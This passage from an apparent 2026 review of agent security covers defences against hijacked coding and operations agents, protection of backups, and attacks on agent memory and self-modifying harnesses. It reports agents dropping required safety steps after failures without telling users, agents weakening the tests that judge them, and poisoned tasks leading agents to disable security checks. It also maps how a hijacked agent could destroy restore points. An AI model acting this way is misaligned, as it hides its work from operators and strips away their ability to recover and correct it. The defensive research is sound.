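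The researchers applied these measures to 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has a Build mode for making changes and a Plan mode that restricts its main agent's file editing. Both modes allow the same 537 outcomes, all of which the agent can produce alone, because Plan mode still allows shell access. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes shell access and allows only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes.

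Codex shows how a setting can remove approval without adding much power. Its Full Access mode allows all 599 outcomes, only two more than the modes with approval. But under Full Access the agent can produce 279 outcomes alone that require a reviewer in those modes.

These figures measure which outcomes are possible but not how likely or harmful they are. They also count a reviewing model as a full participant even if the text that misled the agent would mislead the reviewer too. Operators can usefully list the outcomes that must not happen and check every remaining tool against that list.

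### Tests of purpose-built defences

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with four layers. The first filters text before it reaches the model. The second checks each tool call against rules and sends doubtful calls to a judge model. The third issues a capability token for each tool, which by default lasts 600 seconds and covers 50 calls, and checks that nobody has altered the tool's description. The fourth saves the state every three steps, restores it after a confirmed attack and withdraws the riskier tools. The third layer is a form of capability mediation, but each token covers a whole tool apart from some forbidden file paths, so it is much broader than a grant for one operation on one resource.

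The researchers tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from an existing benchmark, with no attack and then with each of five attacks. They used three types of harness and ran the model DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The table averages the results across the six combinations of harness and reasoning setting.

| Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Attack success | Tasks with a meaningful response |
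|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 52.1% | 93.2% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 43.1% | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 50.2% | 47.6% | 93.3% |
| Pattern detection plus a model that audits reasoning | 49.5% | 46.8% | 93.2% |
| SafeHarness | 33.5% | 30.4% | 90.2% |

Lin and colleagues report that SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and attack success by about 42% on average, compared with no defence. Almost a third of attacks still succeeded. Safety instructions in the prompt added almost no overhead and did better than either of the two filtering defences. SafeHarness lowered attack success by about 11 percentage points compared with those instructions, half the reduction it achieved compared with no defence.

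The attack figures also include harm that no attacker caused. In the breakdown by type of attack, they match the share of tasks that the judge considered unsafe for any reason. About 63% of the full benchmark consists of requests that an agent should refuse, so an agent can be unsafe just by obeying its user. In the simplest harness without extended reasoning, the undefended agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of tasks with no attack and 47.0% of tasks where an attacker had added instructions. SafeHarness reduced these figures to 31.8% and 22.0%. Part of its benefit therefore comes from stopping harmful requests by users, which is worthwhile but doesn't show that it contains a hijacked agent.

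Useful work fell only slightly in two types of harness. In the third, where a second model criticises each action, the share of tasks with a meaningful response in runs without extended reasoning fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to blocked unsafe actions, and the share of attacked tasks that the agent finished safely did rise, from 48.1% to 59.4%. The comparison tests the four layers together, so it can't show how much the tokens contributed.

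In the design described in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), the agent runs in a process that cannot use tools, and a separate process checks every proposed action before carrying it out. The checks start with fixed rules, followed by pattern matching and a trained classifier, then a language model and, if necessary, a person. Fokou tested this design without the agent's model, sending harmful tool calls straight to the second process as a fully hijacked agent might.

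With the default settings, the checks blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the legitimate calls (36%). The two settings differ only in whether the classifier examines seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email. One of the three harmful calls that passed under the default was a command that lists environment variables, which does not seem to belong to any of those seven kinds, so the stricter setting may have blocked it only because the model used in the checks doesn't always give the same answer.

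These results are less certain than they look. Fokou found gaps during testing, added rules and 17 patterns to close them, and reported results for the improved version, so the final score partly measures how well the rules fit attacks he had already seen. The sample of legitimate calls is also small. Even if the system wrongly refused 6% of legitimate calls, a test of 50 would show no false refusals about 4.5% of the time.

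The checks are also slow unless a fixed rule decides the case. The rules took less than a millisecond, but the median check took 1.9 seconds when the pattern and classifier stage decided and 2.1 seconds when the language model did. Fokou expects a faster version of the classifier to remove most of its delay. CapSeal's broker, which uses no model, added well under a millisecond.

Parallax judges actions with a model that isn't shown the user's request or the conversation. This makes the judge harder to manipulate, but it has no way to check whether the user wanted a particular file deleted. A narrow grant of permission could supply that information without exposing the judge to the conversation. Parallax also checks the command that starts a script but not the script itself.

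Many of Fokou's test cases were probably easy to recognise as harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all refused every attack when he tested them without outside protection. In HarnessRisk, attacks often succeeded against capable models because they were requests for a plausible value within a legitimate change. The 98.9% blocking rate may not hold for such attacks.

### Weaknesses the tests share

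None of these experiments ran against the live services that a mediator has to protect. Bai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used imitation services, and Lin and colleagues simulated the tools as well. An imitation can show whether an agent requests a harmful payment, but it is less likely to reproduce a lost reply, an approval that expires just before the money moves, or a payment company with overly broad permissions.

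Using models as judges affects some test results more than others. GPT-5.4 agreed with fixed checks on attack success in 89.7% of a sample of 360 HarnessRisk runs. An error rate near 10% can't explain the difference between 54.7% and 12.6%, but it could easily explain a gap of a few points. In SafeHarness, GPT-4o-mini both judged doubtful calls during the run and assigned the final safety labels. If it mistakes an unsafe action for a safe one, it may let it through and then score the run as safe, which would make the defence look better than it is. The fixed checks in HarnessSecurity-Bench avoid this problem, although they detect only the effects their designers anticipated.

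Lin et al. and Fokou also tested their own designs, using attacks they had chosen or assembled themselves. They published their code, so others can repeat the work, but an independent team would probably look for different attacks. The HarnessSecurity-Bench results deserve more weight on this point because the researchers tested other people's products.

Several of the tested models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have newer replacements, so the success rates may be too high or too low for current models. A newer model might recognise more attacks, or it might be better at finding another route when the harness blocks the first. Structural findings last longer. For example, replacing the model won't close the route through the unrestricted shell in OpenCode's Plan mode as long as that mode keeps the shell.

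The most serious gap is that no attacker adapted to the defences. Lin and colleagues leave open the question of adaptive attackers. Fokou included 26 attacks on the checking process itself, but he wrote them in advance, and the defender, not the attacker, learned from the failures. A real attacker would search for a guard's rare mistakes, as Christodorescu and colleagues warned. Anyone who found one of the three harmful calls that passed could keep using it until someone changed the rules.

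## How can recovery be kept out of the agent's reach?

Most of the tested defences let some harmful actions through, so restore points have to survive an agent that has already gone wrong. Jarmak's rule in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is that no credential available to the agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace recovery material, or shorten how long it is kept.

Rewriting a backup, replacing it or shortening its retention period is less obvious than deleting it but does as much harm. Rewriting or replacing it leaves a file with the right name but the wrong contents. Shortening its retention period makes the backup system delete the file later, which looks like routine cleanup.

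The rule still lets the agent see whether recovery is possible. Jarmak suggests a read-only monitoring page with the backup status, the time of the latest successful snapshot and the results of restore tests. He cites one company's account of a year of using internal agents, in which agents with too little visibility made decisions from partial information.

Jarmak concedes that only practitioners' reports support the rule, with no controlled comparison. One of the reports appears to describe the PocketOS deletion. But an operator can check directly whether a given credential can delete a given backup.

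### Testing the boundary in both directions

In Jarmak's design, the agent normally works under an identity that can only read. To change something, it needs a temporary, escalated identity that covers one operation on one target. The table gives the three tests that Jarmak requires, with examples from a failed release of a shop's order service.

| Identity | Action attempted | Required result | Example |
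|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The prohibited write | The enforcing system denies it | The agent can't roll back the order service |
| Escalated | The intended narrow action | It succeeds | The agent rolls the service back to the approved version |
| Escalated | Adjacent destructive actions | The enforcing system denies them | The agent can't delete the service or its snapshots |

A configuration passes only if all three rows hold. Without the second row, a boundary that blocks everything would pass, and the operator would discover during an outage that the approved rollback is blocked too. The third row detects a token that allows more than its purpose requires, as PocketOS's token for domain names did.

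The denial must come from the cloud service, database or operating system that protects the resource. If the model declines to try, the test shows only how the model behaved that time. The tester should aim destructive attempts at a disposable snapshot, since an attempt will destroy its target if the boundary fails. Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role, permission, delegation path or tool.

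These tests cover only the actions someone thinks to try. For example, the cloud service may refuse an agent's request to delete a snapshot but let the same agent take on an administrator's role that can delete it.

### Drawing the paths to a restore point

Jarmak therefore asks operators to trace every credential, network route and delegated service to the resources it can affect. The result is a graph. Each identity and each resource is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if control of X is enough to use Y, change it or act as it. Let A be everything the agent controls at the start, including any keys in files it can read. Let D be the set of operations that would make the restore points useless. Recovery is protected only if

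Reach(A) ∩ D = ∅

where Reach(A) is everything the arrows lead to from A, in any number of steps.

Suppose a coding agent can merge changes into the repository that describes a company's cloud setup, and a deployment pipeline applies whatever is merged. The pipeline's role can edit backup settings, so the agent can cut backup retention from 30 days to one by changing a single line. If the backup system applies the new setting to old snapshots, it deletes 29 days of them that night. The agent needs no backup credential to cause this, so denying it permission to delete snapshots would not prevent it.

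| Path | How recovery fails | What closes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | The snapshots survive but nobody can read them | Control of the key outside the agent's reach, and a spare copy offline |
| Retention setting | The backup system deletes snapshots early | A minimum retention that the agent cannot change |
| Account closure | The provider deletes the account's contents | Closure rights held by a separate administrator |
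| Deployment pipeline | A merged edit weakens the backup policy | Backup settings kept out of that pipeline |
| Role the agent can assume | The agent acts as a backup administrator | No permission to take on that role or edit who may |
| Customer logins | The snapshots survive but the owner is locked out | A second way in, agreed with the provider beforehand |
| Backup schedule | New snapshots stop and old ones expire | An alert when an expected snapshot is missing |

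Encryption keys are easy to overlook because destroying one leaves every backup in place. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that deleting a key makes all data encrypted under it unrecoverable, unless a copy of the key exists in another region. Its key service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key (30 by default), and the owner can cancel during that time. The key doesn't work during the wait, so restores that need it would fail from the first day. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), written for attacks in which criminals destroy backups before demanding a ransom, also cover the destruction of keys and suggest keeping a master key on paper in a safe.

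Closing an account can destroy even backups that are locked against deletion. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes its backups. An attacker may not need to delete anything, because disabling every login that can reach the backups makes them unusable until access is restored. The NCSC recommends a way to regain access that works when all the customer's own systems are down, such as a passphrase on paper that the customer gives the provider by phone.

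The last path in the table is slow. If an agent switches off the backup schedule, the newest restore point gets a day older each day, and with 30-day retention none remains after 30 days. Locking existing snapshots doesn't prevent this.

A plain graph also doesn't show which arrows involve a delay or need more than one identity. If an operation needs two approvals, the agent can carry it out only if it can reach both approvers, and a 14-day delay gives somebody 14 days to block the operation. Judging what the usual safeguards achieve requires this information.

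### A separate account and a lock on the storage

The most basic safeguard is to keep restore points in a separate account with its own administrators. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* compares three ways to separate a backup store in the Azure cloud from the component that controls dangerous operations on it. The two can be in the same subscription (Azure's unit of billing and administration), in different subscriptions, or in different tenants, which have separate user directories. Microsoft rates using different tenants as the safest option and the hardest to set up.

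Two accounts can still fail together if the agent can get into both. It may run on the laptop of an administrator who is logged in to both, or be able to edit the company's single sign-on system, which issues logins for both. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tests this separation on a small scale, with some backups held by a protected identity and others kept under the agent's own user.

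Write-once storage with a retention lock adds protection against the account's own administrators. The lock prevents a stored snapshot from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS offers this in two modes. In one, governance mode, users with sufficient permission can remove the lock, so an agent that can reach such a permission can change or delete the snapshots. When operators draw the graph, they should look in particular for the permission to remove the lock from a backup vault and the permission to bypass governance retention on stored files.

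In compliance mode, an administrator can still remove the lock during a grace period of at least 72 hours. After that the lock is permanent, and neither AWS nor the root user, the account's most powerful login, can remove it while it protects any backups. The vault's status reads "Locked: true" even during the grace period, so an operator also has to check the lock's start date to know whether it is final.

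Mistakes in a permanently locked vault can't be undone. AWS warns that a backup whose retention is set to "Always" will stay in a locked vault forever, and the customer will keep paying for it. An agent with permission to create backups could do this by accident. To prevent it, the operator can set a maximum retention period, and the service will reject any new backup with a longer one. The operator can also set a minimum, so that the service rejects backups that would expire too soon. A rejection means that no backup was stored, so it needs to raise an alert.

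According to AWS, a vault lock doesn't stop someone with the right permission from sharing a disk snapshot with another account through a different interface, so locked data can still leak. Someone can also disable a machine image, which blocks restores from it until an administrator enables it again. The lock also preserves whatever the snapshot contains, including data that was already corrupt.

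### Pulled backups, delayed deletion and a second approver

In many backup setups, the production machine pushes copies of its data to the backup store, using a credential kept on that machine. An agent running there can find the credential and may be able to overwrite earlier copies with it. If the backup system pulls the data instead, it logs in to production with a read-only credential, and production holds no credential for the store.

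Pulling has two weaknesses. The backup system can read everything, which makes it a valuable target and is a reason to keep agents off its machine. The agent can still affect what the backup system finds, by damaging the data before the next copy or by revoking the system's read access.

A faulty or hijacked agent may also trigger backups in quick succession. If the store keeps a fixed number of copies, new copies replace the oldest ones. A store that keeps the latest 720 snapshots covers 30 days when it receives one an hour, but only 12 hours when it receives one a minute. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed period rather than a fixed number of backups.

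Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse a mistake. In soft-delete, one common form, the provider keeps a deleted backup where customers cannot erase it, while the rest of the system treats it as gone. The NCSC points out that this fails if nobody notices the deletion before the delay ends. The delay has to be longer than the operator takes to notice a deletion, and a warning about the deletion must reach the operator even if the agent has damaged the company's email or monitoring.

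One delay can also be too short relative to another. Suppose a company locks its snapshots for 30 days, and an agent schedules the deletion of their encryption key with the minimum wait of seven days. If nobody notices until day nine, the snapshots will still exist but will be unreadable. New snapshots under the same key should start failing as soon as the deletion is scheduled, so an alert for failed backups would probably reveal the problem in time.

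A second approver protects the settings that the other safeguards depend on. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* describes an exercise at Contoso, a fictional company, in which an attacker obtains one backup administrator's login and destroys the backups within 30 minutes. With multi-user authorisation, the backup administrator must get approval from the owner of a separate component, the Resource Guard, before performing a protected operation.

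| Operation | One administrator | With a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the soft-delete period | Takes effect immediately | Needs the Resource Guard owner's approval |
| Stop backups and delete the data | Takes effect immediately | Needs the Resource Guard owner's approval |
| Remove the second-approver requirement | Takes effect immediately | Needs the Resource Guard owner's approval |

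The third row matters as much as the others, since an agent that could remove the approval requirement would not need anyone's approval. The arrangement also fails if the backup administrator holds a role on the Resource Guard that allows self-approval. Small organisations may let one person hold both jobs under two accounts. That still protects against one stolen credential, but not against an agent working on a computer where both accounts are logged in.

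Approval in Azure normally gives the administrator a role for a limited time, rather than authorising one exact deletion as Zhu and Wang's single-use permits would. An agent that shares the administrator's session can therefore carry out other protected operations until the role expires. Microsoft says the Resource Guard covers only operations on the backups, so an agent with access to the live database can still delete the database without approval.

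### Four rights that belong apart

"Access to backups" can mean permission to create restore points, request a restore, carry out a restore or destroy restore points. An agent that repairs software has good reason to create restore points and request restores, and sometimes to carry out a restore, but never to destroy restore points.

| Right | Suggested holder | Harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Create a restore point | The backup system, on a schedule and at the agent's request | Storage costs |
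| Request a restore | The agent | Needless requests that wear out the approver |
| Carry out a restore | A recovery service, after approval | Good data overwritten, or old data exposed |
| Destroy restore points | An administrator in the recovery account, with a second approver | No way back |

Cloud providers already separate some backup permissions. In Azure, a Backup Operator can make and restore backups but cannot delete them or switch off soft-delete, while a Backup Contributor can do all four. Microsoft recommends the Operator role for automated accounts to limit the harm from a stolen credential.

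That role is still too broad for most agents because it allows them to perform restores. Restoring a snapshot over a live database overwrites everything recorded since the snapshot. It may also give the agent access to records that it has no permission to see today. The Resource Guard can require approval for restores, but this is off by default. The default suits human operators who need to act quickly in an emergency, and anyone who gives the role to an agent should consider changing it.

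If the agent is responsible for creating restore points, recovery depends on it remembering to do so. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a required protection is temporarily unavailable. They gave seven models twelve kinds of task, each with a protective step: copying a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. Then they made the protective service fail, without adding any hostile instructions.

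In 41 of the 249 runs that had a targeted failure and ended normally, the agent dropped the protection after the failure and went ahead. For file changes, where the protection was the copy, this happened in 8 of 84 runs. Including runs with random failures, agents dropped the protection in 50 runs. In 39 of those they still finished the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed. Some agents never used the protections, and even with no failure, 84 of 251 runs lacked a required protection.

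Most of the models were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Ma and colleagues added a check that, before permitting a change to a file, looks for an independent, identical copy of the original, whether or not the agent called the backup tool. In this second experiment, protection was lost 97 times in runs without the check and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it.

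Blocking alone also stopped legitimate work. With GPT-4o mini and a failing service, agents completed 9 of 35 tasks when the harness only refused the unsafe action, and 21 of 33 when it also told them which conditions were missing and how to meet them. A harness should therefore take the snapshot itself before a risky change, refuse the change if the snapshot fails, and tell the agent why. The snapshot must also be somewhere the agent cannot delete it, which the check alone doesn't guarantee.

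### Should a repair agent carry out rollbacks itself?

An agent that has to wait for approval may lose the time it was supposed to save. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, describes two runs with the same fault, a service configured to use the wrong software version. An agent called Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five minutes. In the other run, Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It made the correct rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

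The two runs used different applications, so they can't tell us which agent is better, but they show that an agent can respond faster than most people could read the request. The fault in Keep-agent's run lasted ten minutes, and waiting a few minutes for approval would have cancelled the benefit. Permission to act doesn't guarantee speed, however, since Claude Code spent its time on the wrong repairs.

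A simple calculation helps to decide when review is worth the wait. Let c be the cost of the outage per minute and t the minutes that approval takes. Let p be the chance that the agent proposes a wrong rollback, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L the damage it would do. Review is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c × t

Suppose an outage costs $200 a minute and approving a rollback takes 15 minutes, so waiting costs $3,000. If 5% of proposed rollbacks are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, review prevents a wrong rollback in 4% of cases. It therefore saves money only if a wrong rollback would cost more than $75,000. Switching a service back to its previous version by mistake may cost only another 15 minutes of outage, or $3,000. Restoring a database by mistake may wipe out a day's orders and easily cost more than $75,000.

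*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) automates a similar judgement in a system called GuardedAct. It calculates a rollback confidence for each proposed repair:

RC = 1 − (B ÷ Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

B is the blast radius, an estimate of how much the action could affect, and Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered. The reversibility score r depends on the type of action. The designers used 30 hand-labelled recoveries to set it at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. The system acts alone if RC reaches a threshold and otherwise asks a person.

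A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90 under this formula, however much it affects. A restart scores 0.91 if its blast radius is a tenth of the largest, but only 0.10 if it is the sole candidate, because B then equals Bₘₐₓ. An action's score can therefore change when the list of alternatives changes, even though the action would do the same harm. A fixed r also hides differences between actions of the same type. A configuration rollback is usually easy to reverse, but it is much harder to reverse if the new version has already changed data that the old version cannot read.

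*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network operations agent that uses an absolute limit instead. The system blocks any action whose estimated blast radius exceeds a configured threshold and passes it to a human operator. Below the threshold, it saves a device's configuration before changing it and automatically restores that configuration if the device fails a later check. The rollback undoes the agent's own recent change, so the exact state to restore is already on record.

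*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) is more cautious. It would let agents prepare rollback options in advance but have a person choose between a rollback and a new fix, since it treats that choice as a decision about which risk to accept. That seems right for a database, but if a service worked ten minutes ago and has failed since its last release, waiting for a person will often do more harm than a mistaken rollback.

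It is better to decide which rollbacks an agent may trigger by what they overwrite. A mediator can let the agent return one service to its previous version, once, within an hour of a release, while health checks are failing. Restoring data should require a person's approval, and the recovery service should save the current state first so that a wrong restore can be undone. The service can usually restore the snapshot to a separate database and leave the live data unchanged until someone has compared the two.

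To limit approval fatigue, Jarmak suggests that one approval cover a complete plan for one service and one version. Deletions, credential changes and policy changes should remain separate decisions.

### A failed release, before and after the redesign

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to repair failed releases. The shop takes a snapshot of its database every hour, on the hour. At first the agent uses the same role as the deployment pipeline, because that is the easiest way to let it make repairs.

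| Power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, health checks and deployment settings | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy software | Any version of any service | The order service's previous version only, within an hour of a release |
| Change the production database | Any change | One reviewed change at a time |
| See backup status and restore-test results | Yes | Yes, through a monitoring page |
| Create a snapshot | Yes | By request to the backup system |
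| Restore the database | Yes, over the live data | By request; a person approves and the recovery service restores |
| Delete snapshots or change their retention | Yes | No |
| Control backup keys, roles or the pipeline that sets backup policy | Yes | No |

After the redesign, a backup system in a separate account pulls the snapshots and locks each one for 30 days. The old role could destroy snapshots in at least three ways, by deleting them, changing their retention or scheduling the deletion of their key. The new identity has no way to destroy them, provided the shop has found every role and pipeline that connects the two accounts.

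At 10:05 on 1 June, a new version of the order service starts to fail. The agent restores the previous version within minutes, without waiting for approval. The new version had also altered the customer table, so the agent proposes a script to reverse that change. A person reviews and approves the script, which runs at 10:20. Because of an error that neither the agent nor the reviewer noticed, the script replaces the delivery addresses of 2,000 customers with outdated ones. Every permission works as intended, because the approval covered this script. The shop discovers the error nine days later, at 10:20 on 10 June.

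The backup account then holds 30 × 24 = 720 snapshots. The 216 taken since the script ran contain the wrong addresses, and the other 504 are clean. The newest clean snapshot was taken at 10:00 on 1 June, 20 minutes before the damage. Under the old permissions, an agent that ran short of storage might have deleted the oldest snapshots, which are the clean ones, to make room.

A shorter lock would not have been enough. With seven days of retention the shop would have 168 snapshots, all with the wrong addresses. In general, a clean snapshot is certain to remain if

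time to discovery ≤ retention − interval between snapshots

For this shop the limit is 30 days minus one hour.

Restoring the whole database from the clean snapshot would bring back the correct addresses but discard everything recorded in the nine days and 20 minutes since. At 400 orders a day, the shop would lose about 3,600 orders, which would do it far more harm than the original error.

Instead, the recovery service restores the clean snapshot from 10:00 and the first damaged one, from 11:00, beside the live database. For each of the 2,000 customers, the operator compares the live address with the one in the 11:00 snapshot. If they differ, the customer has corrected the address since, so the operator keeps it. If they match, the operator copies back the address from 10:00. The shop loses no orders, and the method can go wrong only for customers who changed their address between 10:00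 and 11:00 on 1 June. The shop can contact those it can identify from its logs.

The uncertain period is as long as the interval between snapshots. In general, more frequent backups mean less lost data (James L, *Offline backups in an online world*, NCSC, 2019). Snapshots every 15 minutes would cut the uncertain period from an hour to 15 minutes, but the shop would have to store 2,880 of them. Restoring a snapshot cannot bring back the parcels that went to old addresses, and restoring a whole database may even cause an agent to send a payment again, a risk that *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes.

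The lock also sets a deadline for the repair, because the clean snapshot expires at 10:00 on 1 July, which leaves the shop just under 21 days. If the shop needs longer, it can place a legal hold on the snapshot, which on AWS prevents deletion until someone cancels the hold. Permission to place holds can safely be given widely, but permission to cancel them needs the same protection as permission to delete snapshots, because cancelling a hold can lead to the loss of a restore point.

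If the complaints had arrived on 15 July, all the clean hourly snapshots would have expired. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. If the shop had kept a monthly copy from midnight on 1 June, it could still recover the old addresses. But its oldest hourly snapshot would date from 15 June, so it could no longer tell which customers had changed their address between 1 and 15 June.

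## Can an agent's own memory and settings be protected if it must also write them?

An operator can forbid a repair agent to delete snapshots because it never needs to, but the agent's own notes are harder to protect because it has to write them. An agent that works for someone over several weeks saves what it learns in files and reads them again in later sessions. These files are part of its self-state, the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape its later behaviour. The agent needs write access to remember, for example, which testing tool its user prefers, but with that access, a hidden instruction on a web page may lead it to save a false preference that remains after it has left the page. *Always-On Agents* points out that filtering what the model reads today cannot undo an earlier write.

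### When a harmful write looks like a legitimate one

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* examines how far an operating system can protect these files. Suppose an agent adds a 60-byte line to its memory file. The system can see which account made the change, which file it affected, the type of operation and the change in size. All of these are the same whether the line records the user's preference or an attacker's instruction. The study expresses the problem as a condition:

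∃ a ∈ A(R), ∃ ℓ ∈ L(R) : πₒ(a) = πₒ(ℓ)

R is one piece of self-state, such as the memory file. A(R) is the set of operations on it that an attacker causes, and L(R) is the set of legitimate ones. The subscript o stands for what a particular defence can observe, and πₒ(x) is all the information that defence has about operation x. The condition holds if the defence has the same information about at least one harmful operation a and one legitimate operation ℓ, in which case it must allow both or refuse both.

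A defence that also checks the text or its source may be able to tell them apart. The researchers don't claim that every attack meets the condition.

In the threat model, an attacker has already hijacked the agent through something it read. The agent acts under its own account with its normal permissions, and the attacker has no other access to the machine. The agent cannot reach the core of the operating system, the monitoring tools or the protected backups.

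The researchers list 23 types of attack, according to what the attack targets, what it does and how much it changes.

| Target | Change existing text | Add text | Delete content | Remove read permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 sizes | 3 sizes | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions | 4 sizes | 3 sizes | 1 | 1 |
| Configuration | 4 sizes | – | – | 1 |

The changes range in size from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer, which is enough to change a digit or turn on a setting. Removing read permission leaves the text intact, but an agent that treats an unreadable rules file as missing may start work without its rules.

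The researchers ran 55 attacks. In 35 of them, planted content led a model to make a lasting change. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly under the agent's account, so those test the defences but not whether a model would have made the change. For comparison, they recorded 236 clean runs from four workloads: coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance. All runs used a lightweight harness modelled on OpenClaw.

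### Why file permissions failed in one of two ways

To test prevention, the researchers tried six operations on the agent's main memory file: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file of the same name, deleting it, and restoring write permission and then overwriting it.

| Control | Operations blocked | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | 3 of 6 | Replacing, deleting, restoring write permission |
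| Read-only file owned by the administrator | 4 of 6 | Replacing, deleting |
| File marked as immutable | 6 of 6 | None |
| AppArmor, a Linux access-control system | 6 of 6 | None |
| Landlock, a Linux sandboxing system | 6 of 6 | None |

The first two controls did not provide complete mediation. The agent could still replace or delete the protected files because Linux treats either action as a change to the folder, and the agent could write to the folder.

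The other three controls blocked every tested route, but they also refused an update that the operator had approved. That update came from the same account and changed the same file as the blocked attempts, so a rule based only on account and file had to refuse it too. This is a reason not to use these controls on memory, which the agent must update, but they could still be used on permission rules, which the agent never needs to change.

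### Detectors and their false alarms

The researchers then tested nine ways to detect an attack after it happened. They kept 60 of the clean runs out of the training data and used them to measure false alarms.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught, of those it could judge | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any changed file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Changes that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
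| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual patterns of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model, pooled | Unusual size or timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical model, per workload | Unusual size or timing for that workload | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned patterns in size and timing | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
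| Decision tree (CART) | Learned patterns in size and timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| Sums of small trees (FIGS) | Learned patterns in size and timing | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 clean runs in which the agent had updated its self-state and on no other clean runs, so it was detecting changes rather than attacks. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could be applied to only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15 of them.

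If 1% of 10,000 sessions contained attacks like these, the decision tree would catch about 27 of the 100 attacks and raise about 495 false alarms, at the measured rates. AIDE would catch about 95 and raise 5,280 false alarms. These figures are rough because the 60 clean runs cover only 20 different scenarios, but neither detector is accurate enough to trigger an automatic restore.

The operating system was much better at establishing who had changed what. In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, it always identified the changed file and traced the change to the agent. Where it could also check whether the agent had read an outside file before writing, it found that the agent had done so in 12 of 13 attacks and all 13 clean runs. This check couldn't distinguish attacks from normal work, because agents normally read documents and then make notes on them.

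### Restoring the agent's memory

To test recovery, the researchers kept backups under either the agent's own account or a protected one. Both kinds restored the file after ordinary corruption, but only the protected backup worked when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. The researchers then tested protected storage against eight attacks on different kinds of self-state. It restored identical files every time, and the agent passed a separate health check.

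The eight successes show that recovery doesn't require the operating system to tell harmful writes from legitimate ones. But in each case the researchers already knew which restore point was good.

An operator would have to find the point just before the false entry was written. A recent snapshot may contain the entry, while an older one lacks more of what the agent has learned since. A false memory may have no visible effect until a later task uses it, whereas a wrong delivery address leads customers to complain.

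A restore also removes legitimate changes. In the comparison of the two kinds of backup, each successful restore erased the one legitimate update that the researchers had made since the snapshot. In the 236 clean sessions, agents changed an average of 0.99 pieces of self-state per session, with averages from 0.15 for coding to 2.09 for operations. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions in a week wouldn't give the week's loss, because several sessions may change the same file.

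Removing only the bad entries would lose less of the agent's memory. *memorywire* (2026) describes a format for agent memory that logs every write, so an operator can trace a planted entry to the call that stored it and then delete the entry. If the false material is mixed with legitimate memory, the recovery tool sets it aside for a person to review.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents also change their harness, the software that runs them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Harness* that different models need different harnesses and that engineers can't keep adapting them by hand. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that Self-Harness groups an agent's failed runs by type of error, and the same model then writes fixes for its own harness. Some models added code that interrupts them when they keep repeating a failed command.

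These changes can do harm without an attacker. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that agents adapting to new kinds of task can gradually lose earlier abilities. An attacker can make the harm worse. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks in later work. They also cite audits in which agents with write access to the tests that judged them weakened those tests.

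### Checking that a change can be undone

An undo can work on the system where an agent wrote it and fail elsewhere. Suppose an agent raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and writes an undo that sets it back to 30. If another copy of the harness started with 45 seconds, the undo would leave the wrong value, and if a copy had no timeout setting, the undo would create one.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, therefore test each change from many starting states. For a starting state s, the check is

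u(m(s), w(s), r(s)) ≃ s

Here m is the change, u is the undo, and w records the old information the undo will need. The term r(s) lists anything the change opened, such as a network connection, so that the undo can close it. The sign ≃ means the two states match in every part of the harness that the system models, apart from details such as timestamps. In the timeout example, w records both the old value and whether the setting already existed.

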